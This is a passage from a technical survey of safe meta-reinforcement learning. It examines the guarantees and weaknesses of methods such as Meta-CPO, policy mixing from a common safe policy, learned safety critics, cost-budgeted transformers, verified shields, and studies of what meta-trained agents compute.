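Cho and Sun build the constraint into each update. Their method, Meta-CPO, replaces MAML's gradient step with a small optimisation problem. From the current weights $\phi_k$, the agent chooses new weights $\phi$ by solving

$$\max_\phi\; g^\top(\phi-\phi_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12\|\phi-\phi_k\|^2\le\kappa,\quad b+a^\top(\phi-\phi_k)\le0$$

where $g$ and $a$ are the gradients of return and cost, $b$ is the current cost minus the limit, and $\kappa$ keeps the step small enough for these linear approximations to hold. The outer loop differentiates through this problem to improve the starting weights, subject to a cost constraint that averages over the sampled training tasks.

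If the current policy is so far over the limit that no small step can bring it back, the agent ignores the return and only reduces the cost. It is unsafe until its cost falls below the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the starting policy has a cost of 20 on the new task, and each step lowers the cost by 3. The agent runs policies with costs of 20, 17, 14 and 11 before its first feasible one. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore say that Meta-CPO has a guarantee for the adapted policy but not for the exploration that leads to it.

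Even that guarantee does not fully apply to the working program. In their argument, Cho and Sun measure the size of a step by how much the policy's action probabilities change. Their software could not handle this measure for a network of useful size, so they used the plain distance between weights instead, which they acknowledge can compromise the guaranteed improvement.

The experiments included tasks well outside those the theorems cover. In one, a simulated car trained to drive in circles with a radius between 0.7 and 1.0, among three to seven hazards. The test used radii from 1.2 to 1.5, seven to twelve hazards, and a cost limit of 5 instead of 10. Meta-CPO adapted to meet the lower limit, while the other methods were unstable or failed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from three training runs and covers one kind of shift.

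### Safety at every adaptation step

An agent can avoid the unsafe phase if it starts from a feasible policy and every update preserves feasibility. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this form. Meta-training looks for a starting policy $\pi_\phi$ that gives high returns after adaptation and also satisfies the cost limits on every task in the family, rather than on average. With a single cost, the update on a new task $M$ has a closed form:

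$$\pi_M(a\mid s)\propto\exp\left(f_\phi(s,a)+\frac1\eta\left[A_M(s,a)-u\,A^c_M(s,a)\right]\right)$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the starting policy's score for each action. The advantage $A_M(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ minus the policy's average return from that state, and $A^c_M$ is the same quantity for cost. The multiplier $u$ sets how strongly cost counts against an action, and $\eta$ controls the step size. If the starting policy is feasible and the step is suitably small, the new policy is also feasible and has at least as high a return. The agent can repeat the step from the new policy, so every policy in the sequence is feasible.

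The update uses both advantages on the new task, which the agent does not know in advance. Ni and Kamgarpour say the guarantee assumes that the test task is known. An agent without a model of the task would have to estimate the advantages from experience, and a cautious starting policy provides the least data about the actions it avoids, including the dangerous ones. The stated bound has no term for errors in these estimates.

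There is also a price in return. Let

$$\Delta=\frac{4\gamma\,\alpha A_c^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R$$

where $A_c^{\max}$ is the largest cost advantage, $R$ measures how widely the tasks spread, and $\alpha$ is a further constant. If the designer insists on strict feasibility, the theorem compares the agent's return only with the best policy under a limit tightened by $\Delta$. To compare it with the true optimum, the designer has to accept violations of up to $\Delta$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 39,600, while total cost cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. The other factors must therefore multiply to less than about 0.0025 for $\Delta$ to stay below the largest possible cost.

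In experiments on simulated walking and collision avoidance, Xu and Zhu plot the highest cost on any test task, which is more informative about safety than an average. They report that their method complied strictly with the limits, and that training was up to 70% faster and testing up to 50% faster than with earlier methods.

*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* considers physical robots that meet tasks in sequence. It applies a mask to the learned policy that reduces the probability of unsafe actions to a sufficiently small value. That value must be smaller the longer the robot runs, since a 0.1% chance per step becomes a 63% chance of at least one unsafe action over 1,000 steps. The mask also requires a way to identify unsafe actions.

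### Starting safe and mixing in better policies

Ni and Kamgarpour drop the assumption that the agent knows the test task. Their algorithm extends Policy Collection-Elimination, a method by Ye and colleagues that tries stored policies in order of their recorded return and discards any that do not perform as recorded. Running a stored policy directly could be dangerous because the best policy for one task may be infeasible on another.

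Training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm:

1. The algorithm samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set of representatives, so that nearly every sampled task lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of one of them. If the estimate of how much of the distribution they cover is too uncertain, it doubles the sample and starts again.
2. For each representative task, it computes a near-optimal policy and records that policy's return and safety margin.
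3. It finds one policy $\pi_s$ with a margin of at least $\xi$ on all the representatives. Xu and Zhu's training method can do this by repeatedly improving the policy on whichever task it currently violates most.

The simultaneous Slater's condition guarantees that such a policy exists. Any new task close to a representative task has nearly the same dynamics and costs, so $\pi_s$ keeps most of its margin on the new task.

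On the real task, the agent starts with $\pi_s$ alone. It then picks the stored policy $\pi_l$ with the highest recorded return and runs the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi_s+\alpha\,\pi_l$$

At the start of each episode the agent picks $\pi_l$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_s$ otherwise, and follows that policy until the episode ends. The expected cost of the mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' expected costs. If the expected cost of $\pi_s$ is below the limit, the mixture can therefore include a riskier $\pi_l$ and still meet the limit in expectation, provided $\alpha$ is small enough.

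For example, take $\gamma=0.9$ and costs scaled so that no policy's margin can fall below −10, and let $\pi_s$ have a margin of 1. Leaving out small corrections, the algorithm sets the first positive weight at $1/21$, or about 4.8%. Even if $\pi_l$ has the worst possible margin, the mixture's margin is $(20-10)/21\approx0.48$, still positive. The agent compares the average reward and cost of its episodes with the recorded values. If the differences are larger than chance and approximation error would explain, it discards $\pi_l$ and returns to $\pi_s$ before trying the next candidate. Otherwise, the ratio of $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$ grows by about half at each update. In the example, $\pi_l$ runs in more than half of the episodes after eight further updates and in more than 95% after fifteen.

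The theorem states that, with high probability, every mixture the agent deploys is feasible. Its other conclusion limits the regret over $K$ episodes to the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{CK}}{(1-\gamma)^2\xi}+\frac{\epsilon K}{\xi(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where $C$ is the number of representative tasks needed to cover all but a share $\delta$ of the distribution. Without the mixing, the same approach bounds the total violation over the $K$ episodes, but individual policies along the way can be unsafe.

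"High probability" here means a probability of at least $1-26\delta-9\delta\ln C$. The constants are large, so if $C$ is 20, setting $\delta=0.01$ gives a confidence of only 47%. Reaching 95% takes a $\delta$ of about 0.0009. If the algorithm keeps 20 representatives, it then samples about 970 million simulated tasks before it stops, and it compares every pair.

Testing is slow as well. In the example with a margin of 1 and a million planned episodes, the formula requires the agent to run $\pi_s$ alone for about 71,000 episodes before the first mixture. At one minute each, that is seven weeks of continuous running. With a margin of 5, the wait falls to about 2,800 episodes. An engineer could probably use far fewer episodes without trouble, but the proof would not cover that.

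### What safety costs in samples

Ni and Kamgarpour put the number of samples needed from the test task, up to logarithms, at

$$\frac{C}{\xi^2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}$$

to obtain a feasible policy within order $\epsilon$ of the best, where $C$ now counts representatives at the finer spacing $\xi\epsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. The best comparable method without meta-training replaces $C$ with $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In a grid of 49 cells with four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, that is about 96,000. Meta-training pays off if far fewer representatives are enough.

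The number of representative tasks needed depends mostly on how many independent ways the tasks can vary. The safety proof requires $\epsilon$ to be below $\xi/1{,}538$ at $\gamma=0.9$. With $\xi=1$, covering the tasks at that spacing takes on the order of 1,500 representatives if they vary evenly along one parameter, and 3.6 billion if they vary evenly along three. Ni and Kamgarpour note that training offers little benefit for tasks spread evenly across many dimensions, as opposed to tasks concentrated around typical values.

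They also prove a matching lower bound. For some task distributions, every algorithm needs at least as many samples as the expression above, up to logarithmic factors, even if it can query any state and action of the test task directly. The hard tasks differ only in one transition probability, and the agent has to work out which one has changed. The bound includes a factor of $1/\xi^2$ that is absent for unconstrained problems, so a small safety margin makes learning harder for every method.

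The lower bound applies even to algorithms that only need their final policy to be feasible. An algorithm that also stays safe during learning matches this bound, so safe exploration does not increase the order of the sample count in these worst cases, provided that a common safe policy with margin $\xi$ exists.

### The gridworld test

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a seven-by-seven grid where the agent has to reach a goal and two columns contain unsafe cells, each with a cost of 10 per visit. Tasks differ only in a noise level between 0 and 0.5, which sets how often a random move replaces the agent's choice. The best route runs between the two unsafe columns when there is little noise and along the edge of the grid when there is more. A policy that is feasible at the highest noise level is feasible at all the others, so they used the optimal policy for a noise level of 0.5 as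 $\pi_s$.

On ten test tasks, the algorithm stayed within the limit and had about half the regret of the best of three competitors, including Xu and Zhu's method. The competitors all started from the same $\pi_s$ and also stayed safe, so the test shows that the algorithm learns faster but not that it is safer. With no violations in ten tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ordering the tasks by a single number also made the hardest part of training easy.

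The cost limit in this test was 1.5, with $\gamma=0.9$. A single visit to an unsafe cell after five steps adds $10\times0.9^5\approx5.9$ to the discounted cost, so a feasible policy could make such a visit in a quarter of episodes. It could also enter an unsafe cell once in every episode, provided it did so after at least 19 steps. Li and colleagues instead define safety by the probability that an episode contains no violation.

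Mixing policies makes this difference more important. If $\alpha$ is 5% and $\pi_l$ crashes every time, the mixture can still be feasible even though the agent crashes in one episode out of twenty. The theorem limits how often the agent runs an untested policy, but nothing restrains that policy once it is running.

### When no single policy is safe

The result depends on the simultaneous Slater's condition, which can fail. For example, an agent may reach a road junction where the hazard is on the left in one task and on the right in another. The agent cannot stop or turn back, and nothing at the junction distinguishes the tasks. Hitting the hazard has a cost of 1, so a policy that turns left with probability $q$ has an expected cost of $q$ in the first task and $1-q$ in the second. These costs add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. For any limit below 0.5, no single policy is feasible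 on both tasks.

Each task is easy on its own. With a limit of 0.05, the agent can turn away from the hazard and stay 0.05 below the limit, so Slater's condition holds for each task separately. The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing which task the agent faces, and more training cannot remove it.

No algorithm can avoid the requirement for a common safe policy. The agent chooses its first policy on a new task before it has any data from that task, so a guarantee of safe exploration on every task in the family requires this policy to be feasible on all of them. If the guarantee covers all but a small share of tasks, the first policy must be feasible on all but that share. The positive margin $\xi$ is an additional assumption that gives the agent room to try policies other than $\pi_s$.

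A warning sign at the junction would solve the problem, because one policy could then turn away from whichever side the sign marks. If the agent passes the sign before the junction, it has to remember what the sign showed. The policies in Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem depend only on the current state, so a designer would have to include that memory in the state.

If the agent can stop, stopping is safe in both tasks, but an agent that always stops never learns where the hazard is. With a limit of 0.05, the agent would first stand still for more than 30 million episodes, according to the formula for the waiting time. The algorithm's first mixture would then send it left in about one episode in 400, and it would learn which side is dangerous by occasionally running into the hazard, within that limit.

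### Where the conditions are plausible

The guarantee also requires the real task to come from the distribution that the simulator used. Ni and Kamgarpour leave shifts in that distribution to future work. Their proof does show that, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 1, the starting policy $\pi_s$ stays feasible on any task within a distance of about 0.005 of a representative, even if the task comes from outside the distribution. That distance is a change of half a percentage point in the transition probabilities. Beyond it, $\pi_s$ itself may be unsafe. The agent might notice that its costs do not match the records, but it would then discard the current candidate and run $\pi_s$ again.

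These conditions seem most realistic for a slow warehouse robot. It can stop without endangering anyone, its layouts and loads vary within ranges that the operator can measure, and the operator can reasonably limit how often it bumps into shelves on average. The conditions may also be realistic for a robot hand if the worst outcome is a dropped object. Simulators for such hands already draw friction and joint damping from bounded ranges, but varying several of these parameters at once would quickly increase the number of representatives.

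A car at motorway speed is more like the junction example, because an emergency stop can itself cause a crash. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest that the condition holds for autonomous driving if one policy avoids all collisions in every task, but that is hard to achieve when road surfaces and other drivers' behaviour vary. Insulin dosing is similarly difficult. Simulators of diabetic patients exist, but too much insulin and too little are both dangerous, and two patients may have no safe dose in common. In that case, no single dosing policy is safe for both unless measurements taken before the first dose can tell them apart. A limit on expected cost also suits insulin dosing poorly, because it can treat a rare fatal overdose as equivalent to frequent mild ones.

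## Experiments with learned safety limits and fallback controllers

The theorems on safe adaptation require a policy that is safe on every task the agent could meet, which is often unavailable. Researchers have therefore trained agents to predict which actions are dangerous, and added fallback controllers that take over when an action looks too risky or the task looks unfamiliar. These methods often reduce safety violations considerably in simulation. Several come with theorems, but these either describe an idealised version of the system or contain error terms whose size on a new task is unknown.

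### Learning risk from earlier accidents

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation. At each step, the agent takes the action chosen by its reward-seeking policy if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise, it takes the action of a recovery policy that minimises the estimated risk. The critic learns with MAML from stored data on earlier environments so that it adapts quickly to new dynamics.

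In one test, a simulated half-cheetah or ant had to run with a joint that had lost power. MESA had roughly half as many violations in new environments as earlier methods, with a similar return. The training data contained only complete failures, but when the joints lost only part of their power, MESA still had fewer violations than a critic trained on all the data at once. In two simple navigation tests, its advantage over that critic was small, perhaps because safe behaviour hardly differed between environments.

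However, MESA needs data from the new environment before the agent starts, and those data have to include violations. For the half-cheetah, Luo and colleagues supplied 40,000 steps with about 2,400 violations. A quarter of the data, which would include about 600 violations, was enough, but results got worse with an eighth. Luo and colleagues suggest that accident logs from earlier deployments could supply such data. That may work for a robot whose joints have failed before, but there are no such logs for a new kind of task.

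### Safety as a function of belief

Li and colleagues let the agent's estimate of risk change as it learns which task it is facing. They define the safety value $Q(x,b,u)$ as the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes action $u$ in physical state $x$ with belief $b$, and acts as safely as possible afterwards. It satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$Q(x,b,u)=g\sum_{o}O(o\mid x,b,u)\,\max_{u'}Q(x',b',u')$$

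Here $g$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise. $O$ is the probability of the next observation $o$, averaged over tasks according to the belief, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the state and belief after that observation.

Suppose an action is safe in task A and fatal in task B, and the agent assigns probability 0.99 to being in A. Under that belief, the agent has a 0.99 chance of surviving the action and learning that it is in A, where it can stay safe, and a 0.01 chance of entering an unsafe state. The action's computed safety is therefore 0.99, although its true safety in B is zero. If the agent can first run a harmless test that reveals the task, and each task has a safe course of action, the test has a safety value of 1, so a policy that maximises safety would run the test first.

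Li and colleagues use the safety value as a filter. If the value of the agent's chosen action is below a threshold, a second policy, trained only for safety, chooses the action instead. With a threshold of 0.95, the filter allows the action in the example. If the agent's belief is accurate, one in a hundred of the tasks that lead to that belief is B, and the agent dies whenever the task is B.

The equation also has unwanted solutions, such as a function that is zero everywhere. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the episode ends with a small probability after each step, which leaves only one solution. The value is then the probability of staying safe until the episode randomly ends. If the chance of ending is 1% per step, a policy that is certain to fail at step 500 still has a safety value of 0.993. They prove that the value approaches the true safety value as the chance of ending goes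 to zero.

The theorem applies to an agent that knows the dynamics and safety limits of every task in a finite set and updates its belief over those tasks exactly. If the real task is not in the set, the agent's belief in it stays at zero, and the agent can compute a safety of 1 for an action that is fatal in the real task.

The working system replaces the belief with a learned encoder and the safety value with a trained network. At each step it draws one task vector from the encoder's output and evaluates the action for that vector alone. If each vector represented a single task, the filter in the example would detect the danger in only about 1% of draws. In the other draws it would rate the action completely safe, so a stricter threshold would not help. The system also does not check whether the safety policy's action meets the threshold.

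Li and colleagues tested the system on a half-cheetah with a speed limit. In one benchmark the cheetah had to run forwards or backwards. In the other it had to match target velocities between 0 and 3 with a limit of 1.5, so safety and reward sometimes conflicted. PEARL, which has no safety mechanism, earned high returns but committed many violations. A version of PEARL that limits expected cost committed fewer, and the new system committed almost none while earning competitive returns. These results come from three training runs. Li and colleagues left out the gradient-based safe methods, including Xu and Zhu's, because they could not get those methods to perform well with the same amount of experience.

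The dynamics and the speed limit were the same in every task, and only the reward changed. Under Li and colleagues' definition, safety then depends only on the robot's physical state, not on the belief. The experiments support the claim that a learned filter can enforce a known limit while the agent adapts to a new reward, but they do not test the situation in the example, where an action is safe in one task and fatal in another.

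### Giving the agent a cost budget

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* introduces SCARED, which trains a transformer to adapt with fixed weights while keeping its costs within a budget. The transformer receives the history of rewards and costs together with the budget that remains in the current episode. The budget starts at a level $d$ that the user chooses, and every cost reduces it. Training maximises

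$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\Big]-\lambda\sum_k\big[\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)]-d\,\big]_+$$

where $G$ and $G_c$ are the return and total cost of episode $\tau_k$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises as long as the expected cost of the worst episode is above the budget. The notation $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so a cheap episode cannot pay for an expensive one. With a budget of 5 and expected costs of 3 and 6, the penalty is $\lambda$, whereas simply adding the differences would give −1 and no penalty at all.

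The theorem for SCARED covers fixed points, where the updates no longer change the policy or $\lambda$. At any fixed point, the policy meets the cost limit and has the highest return of all policies that do. Conversely, every such optimal policy corresponds to a fixed point. The theorem assumes a standard duality condition and that each update finds the exact best policy for the current $\lambda$. The paper does not prove that training reaches a fixed point, and the theorem does not guarantee that the cost limit holds on a test distribution that differs from the training tasks.

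In the main tests, the agent is not told where the goal or the obstacles are. In a nine-by-nine grid, 25 of the 81 cells contain obstacles. The agent can discover an obstacle only by stepping on it, and each collision has a cost of 1. No agent can reliably avoid every obstacle in its first episode, so the budget has to allow some collisions. Goals and obstacles lie mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing.

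The paper calls these test tasks out-of-distribution because the training and test distributions separate completely as a parameter $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The experiments use $\alpha=0.5$, which gives every cell a positive probability in both, so the test layouts are in the support of the training distribution. The shift is still large. Under the paper's Euclidean distance, 72% of training goals but only 23% of test goals are within about three cells of the centre, and a goal in a corner is nearly ten times as likely in testing as in training. For a layout with 25 obstacles, such ratios roughly multiply, so a limit on the training failure rate gives no useful limit on the test failure rate.

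As SCARED gained experience on the shifted tasks, its return rose and its cost fell. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget, and a larger budget led to higher returns. Kwon and colleagues, who later used SCARED as a baseline, report that in the grid it reached the goal in 62% of episodes at an average cost of 1.66, with budgets between 1 and 15. Xu and Zhu's method, whose guarantee requires a feasible starting policy, often exceeded its limit in the same tests. In one of them, its average cost was about 6 with a budget of 1.

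### Checking actions against the remaining budget

SCARED's policy can still choose an action that is likely to exceed the budget, since nothing checks the action before the agent takes it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added such a check. Four networks predict the total future cost of each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $\hat Q_C(a)$. If $B$ is the remaining budget and $\pi(a)$ the probability that SCARED gives the action, its new weight is

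$$w(a)=\pi(a)\exp\big(-[\hat Q_C(a)-B]_+\big)$$

Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the agent has two possible actions, with predicted costs of 1 and 5. The second exceeds the budget by 3, so the shield multiplies its weight by $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. If SCARED gave both actions equal probability, the agent now takes the second about 5% of the time. If SCARED gave the second action a probability of 99%, the agent still takes it 83% of the time. Kwon and colleagues chose this soft rule because a strict ban is sensitive to prediction errors. The two rules performed similarly in most tests.

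The table shows how the shield changed SCARED's results. The first three tests have hidden obstacles and use the shifted layouts, while the last two use new target velocities from the training range. The changes are averages over different budgets.

| Test | SCARED's cost per episode | Change in return with shield | Change in cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1.66 | +54% | −44% |
| Point robot | 4.00 (from episode 3) | +36% | −2% |
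| Car robot | 2.95 (from episode 2) | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | 1.34 | +31% | −74% |
| Half-cheetah | 1.84 | −39% | −81% |

For the point robot, the shield initially raised the cost. From the third episode on, it lowered the cost by 25%, but the reduction over all episodes was only 2%. The car robot showed the same pattern. The higher early cost is a serious weakness for safe exploration, because the agent knows least about a new task in the early episodes. Most budget violations occurred when the budget was close to zero, which is where a user who wants hardly any accidents would set it.

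Kwon and colleagues prove that the safety margin, the remaining budget minus the predicted cost, can shrink in one step by at most the sum of two errors, one in the cost networks and one in the predicted next state. They state that the result "does not certify closed-loop safety", meaning safety over a whole run of the shielded agent. Summing the errors over an episode limits the episode's cost only if a term is added for each time the agent picks an action other than the lowest-cost one.

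They also measured how often the cost networks passed a check closely related to the first error. The networks passed at about 90% of steps for the ant and the two robots with hidden obstacles, 72% in the grid and 71% for the half-cheetah. The prediction would therefore be too low at about eight steps of a 30-step episode in the grid. Taking the highest of four predictions was meant to prevent this, but for the point robot and the half-cheetah it made the check fail slightly more often than taking their average.

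### Detecting an unfamiliar task

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar task could stop or hand over to a cautious controller. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reconstruct the next state from the current one and the policy's action. Large reconstruction errors indicate unfamiliar dynamics. The paper uses "out-of-distribution" to cover tasks outside the support, states that the agent rarely visited in training, and transitions that are random by nature. Their detector improved on earlier ones by up to 17%.

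Prashant and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which compares each new error with errors on a calibration set from the training environment. They describe the result as guaranteed detection at a chosen confidence level. But because the calibration set contains only familiar transitions, it can control how often the detector raises a false alarm but not what share of shifts it misses, which depends on how the new task differs.

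Reducing either the false alarm rate or the rate of missed shifts increases the other. A threshold that only 5% of familiar transitions exceed can produce about ten false alarms in 200 steps. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 steps to 5%, the rate per step has to be about 0.005%. Only the most extreme errors then trigger the detector, so it misses more of the moderate shifts. It can't detect some shifts at any threshold. If the goal on the circle moves to the far left, the agent's steps still take it where they did in training, and only the rewards change. A hidden hole may likewise leave the dynamics unchanged until the agent falls in.

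*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) built the cautious controller into the same network as the ordinary one. Its four-legged robot uses recent experience to infer a vector describing its current dynamics. An additional random input produces several estimates of this vector, which agree when the recent experience is familiar. When the estimates differ by more than a threshold, the robot moves the vector towards a value reserved for robust behaviour. During training with that value, an adversary pushed the robot in the directions that reduced its return most.

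Queeney and colleagues report strong performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, both in simulation and on a physical robot. But training only makes the estimates agree on familiar histories. It does not ensure that they disagree on every unfamiliar one, and several estimates can be wrong in the same way. The policy's robustness also depends on the disturbances used in training, so a policy that withstands pushes may not cope with a broken joint.

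A system can also monitor harm directly. *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries policies suited to its training tasks and stops each trial once the trial's cost passes a threshold. The agent then scores the trials on return and cost, and infers its task from the best ones. The cut-off responds to any shift that causes costs, whatever the dynamics, but only after the agent has incurred them. Costs also add up across trials, and the cut-off cannot help if the first violation is fatal.

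The earlier limit of 3.84% on failures in deployment counted all unfamiliar tasks, 2% of the total, as failures. A fallback controller could lower that limit. Suppose a detector misses 10% of unfamiliar tasks, and the fallback controller fails on 2% of those it takes over. The failure rate on unfamiliar tasks is then at most 11.8%, and the overall limit falls to 2.08%, provided that false alarms cause no extra failures. To claim this limit, a developer needs to know the detector's miss rate on unfamiliar tasks, and could estimate it only from a representative sample of them.

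### Shields verified against a model

A verified shield does not have to recognise that a task is unfamiliar. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes the general approach, in which a monitor replaces an action with a fallback unless it can prove that the action is safe in a model of the environment. The proof does not depend on how the agent was trained, so the same shield could protect an agent trained with MAML, RL² or VariBAD, even if the agent chose terrible actions on a new task.

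The proof depends on the model. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second and the model assumes that it can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It then needs 0.5 metres to stop, so the shield lets it keep its speed until it is that far from a shelf. On a wet floor where it can brake only half as hard, it needs a full metre, so it hits the shelf at about 1.4 metres per second. The proof is still correct for the dry floor. If the model also covers the wet floor, the robot is safe on both but brakes earlier than necessary on the dry one.

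When the dynamics are unknown, a shield has to rely on a learned model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that statistical errors in a single learned model undermine the safety guarantee, so it learns a set of models that contains the true one with high confidence and permits only behaviour that is safe enough in all of them. For example, if a robot slipped in 1% of 1,000 independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true slip probability below 5.3% with 95% confidence, and the shield has to allow for the higher figure. With 100,000 trials, that figure falls to 1.4%. The safety guarantee holds during learning as well as afterwards.

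Those trials have to come from the environment where the shield is used. On a new task, a shield that relies on data from earlier tasks can be wrong with high confidence, while one that starts without data has to block most actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield while the agent learns. It assumes that the environment does not change and that the designer knows its states and which transitions are possible, so the agent has to learn only their probabilities. For example, if the floor can give way in the new task and the model does not include that transition, the agent can fall through even while obeying the shield.

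*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) comes closest to meta-reinforcement learning, because its tasks differ in parameters that the agent cannot observe. Its shield combines a learned predictor of the next state with conformal prediction, which uses the predictor's recent errors to estimate how wrong it may be. If the shield finds an action that it classifies as safe, the next state is safe with probability above $1-\delta$. If it finds none, it samples several actions and takes the one with the largest predicted clearance. The paper bounds the average cost rate, which still allows occasional violations.

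*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* criticises another common approach, modelling unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes (a statistical model of smooth functions), because the resulting guarantees depend on assumptions about the unknown function that are almost impossible to check by experiment. In the paper's framework, the designer writes a model with unknown parameters and proves safety for any values they might take, and observations narrow the range of values during operation. For the warehouse robot, the unknown parameter could be the floor's grip. The shield would start by assuming the weakest braking that the designer considers possible, then allow higher speeds near the shelves as measurements rule out a wet floor.

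## Studies of what trained agents have learned

A shield can restrict an agent's actions even if nobody knows how the agent chooses them. If researchers knew, they might be able to prove directly how the agent will behave on a new task, so several groups have studied what meta-trained agents compute. They have identified the algorithm almost completely in some very small networks and roughly in larger ones, but no explanation so far provides a guarantee for an agent the size of AdA.

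A programmer wrote MAML's update rule, so part of how it adapts to a new task is already known. RL² instead learns its procedure for turning experience into better actions. That procedure is spread over all the network's frozen weights, and the intermediate results in its memory are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Ye and colleagues could prove a regret bound for Policy Collection-Elimination because they knew its steps. To do the same for RL², a researcher first has to work out the steps it follows.

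### Comparing trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones

Meta-training maximises average return over tasks, and a Bayes-optimal agent achieves the highest possible average, so perfect training should produce Bayes-optimal behaviour on the training distribution. Earlier theoretical work also claimed that the trained network's memory would track the same statistics as a Bayesian agent. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both claims on 14 tasks simple enough that the optimal agent is known. In ten of them, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as tosses of a coin with unknown bias. In the other four, it chose between two bandit arms. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

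The trained agents were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agents in their predictions and in their total reward on the bandit problems. Ten training runs with different initial weights all converged to the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' internal workings using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if each state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that the states still correspond after each input and the outputs are the same. The optimal agent for coin tosses only has to remember how many heads and tails it has seen. The researchers trained a small network to translate between these counts and the recurrent network's memory, then checked whether the outputs still agreed after translation.

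The optimal agents simulated the trained ones well, but the trained agents did not always simulate the optimal ones. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the optimal agent ends up in the same state after either. A trained network may be in a different state after each, and no translation can turn the optimal agent's single state into both. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is the cause, since training does not reward a network for merging equivalent histories.

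The structural evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. In the bandit problems, the translated memory states often matched about as well before training as after. A large random network probably gives every history its own memory state, so a translator can recover the counts even though the network has learned nothing. The comparison also uses only the main directions in which the trained network's memory varies, which account for 88% to 97% of the variance.

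The tests also cover only a small fraction of the possible histories. Mikulik and colleagues evaluated each comparison on 500 episodes, but a bandit with two arms that each either give a reward or don't has four possible outcomes per step, and so $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories over 20 steps. In the bandit problems, the trained agent generated the test histories itself, so the comparison provides little evidence about histories that this agent rarely produces. Mikulik and colleagues name coverage as the main difficulty in applying their method to more complex agents.

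Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that an RL² agent's memory acts as a belief about which task it is in. They compared RL² with a second agent, whose memory they erased after every episode. From the second episode on, they told this agent which task it was in. In a bandit problem where one of two arms always gives a reward, both agents guessed on the first pull and then chose correctly, for an average reward of 9.5 out of 10. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

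Alver and Precup conclude that the memory holds a belief. Their result shows that the memory carries enough information to identify the task, but a network that stored only the last successful action would behave the same way. With two tasks and no noise, one observation is enough to identify the task, so the experiment can't distinguish a graded belief from a switch between two states.

An agent can also match an algorithm's performance while running a different one. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines DPT, the transformer that learns to predict the best action from a sample of experience. In theory, DPT performs Thompson sampling if it has unlimited training data and a sufficiently flexible network. Thompson sampling has proven regret bounds, which would carry over to DPT if it ran that algorithm.

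In an ordinary bandit problem with Gaussian or win-or-lose rewards, a Bayesian agent needs only the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm. Rearranging its past experience should therefore not change its action probabilities. Those probabilities should also equal their own average after the agent imagines $m$ further steps using its own predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a\mid D_{n+m})\mid D_n\right]=\pi(a\mid D_n)$$

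where $D_n$ is the experience from the first $n$ steps. If an agent now chooses arm A with probability 60%, imagined evidence may raise or lower that figure, but it should still average 60%.

DPT failed every test in which Chen and colleagues rearranged its experience or altered individual rewards in ways that a Bayesian agent would ignore. DPT does not predict rewards, so to test the averaging condition, they built two variants that do. The first failed in every setting. The second failed in all but two, even though its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling in Gaussian bandits. Making the network ignore the order of its inputs fixed only the test that reordered them. With 5,000 samples per test, even a small systematic difference is enough to fail, so an agent could fail and still choose well. But because DPT failed these tests, a regret bound for Thompson sampling cannot simply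 be applied to it.

Even an exactly Bayes-optimal agent might not be safe, because it gives no weight to tasks outside its prior. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) adds that such an agent acts in new situations as if it knew the uncertainty it faces. The paper changes meta-training to produce agents that respond to risk and to their own lack of knowledge, and reports that this works in basic decision-making experiments.

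### Which algorithms transformers run

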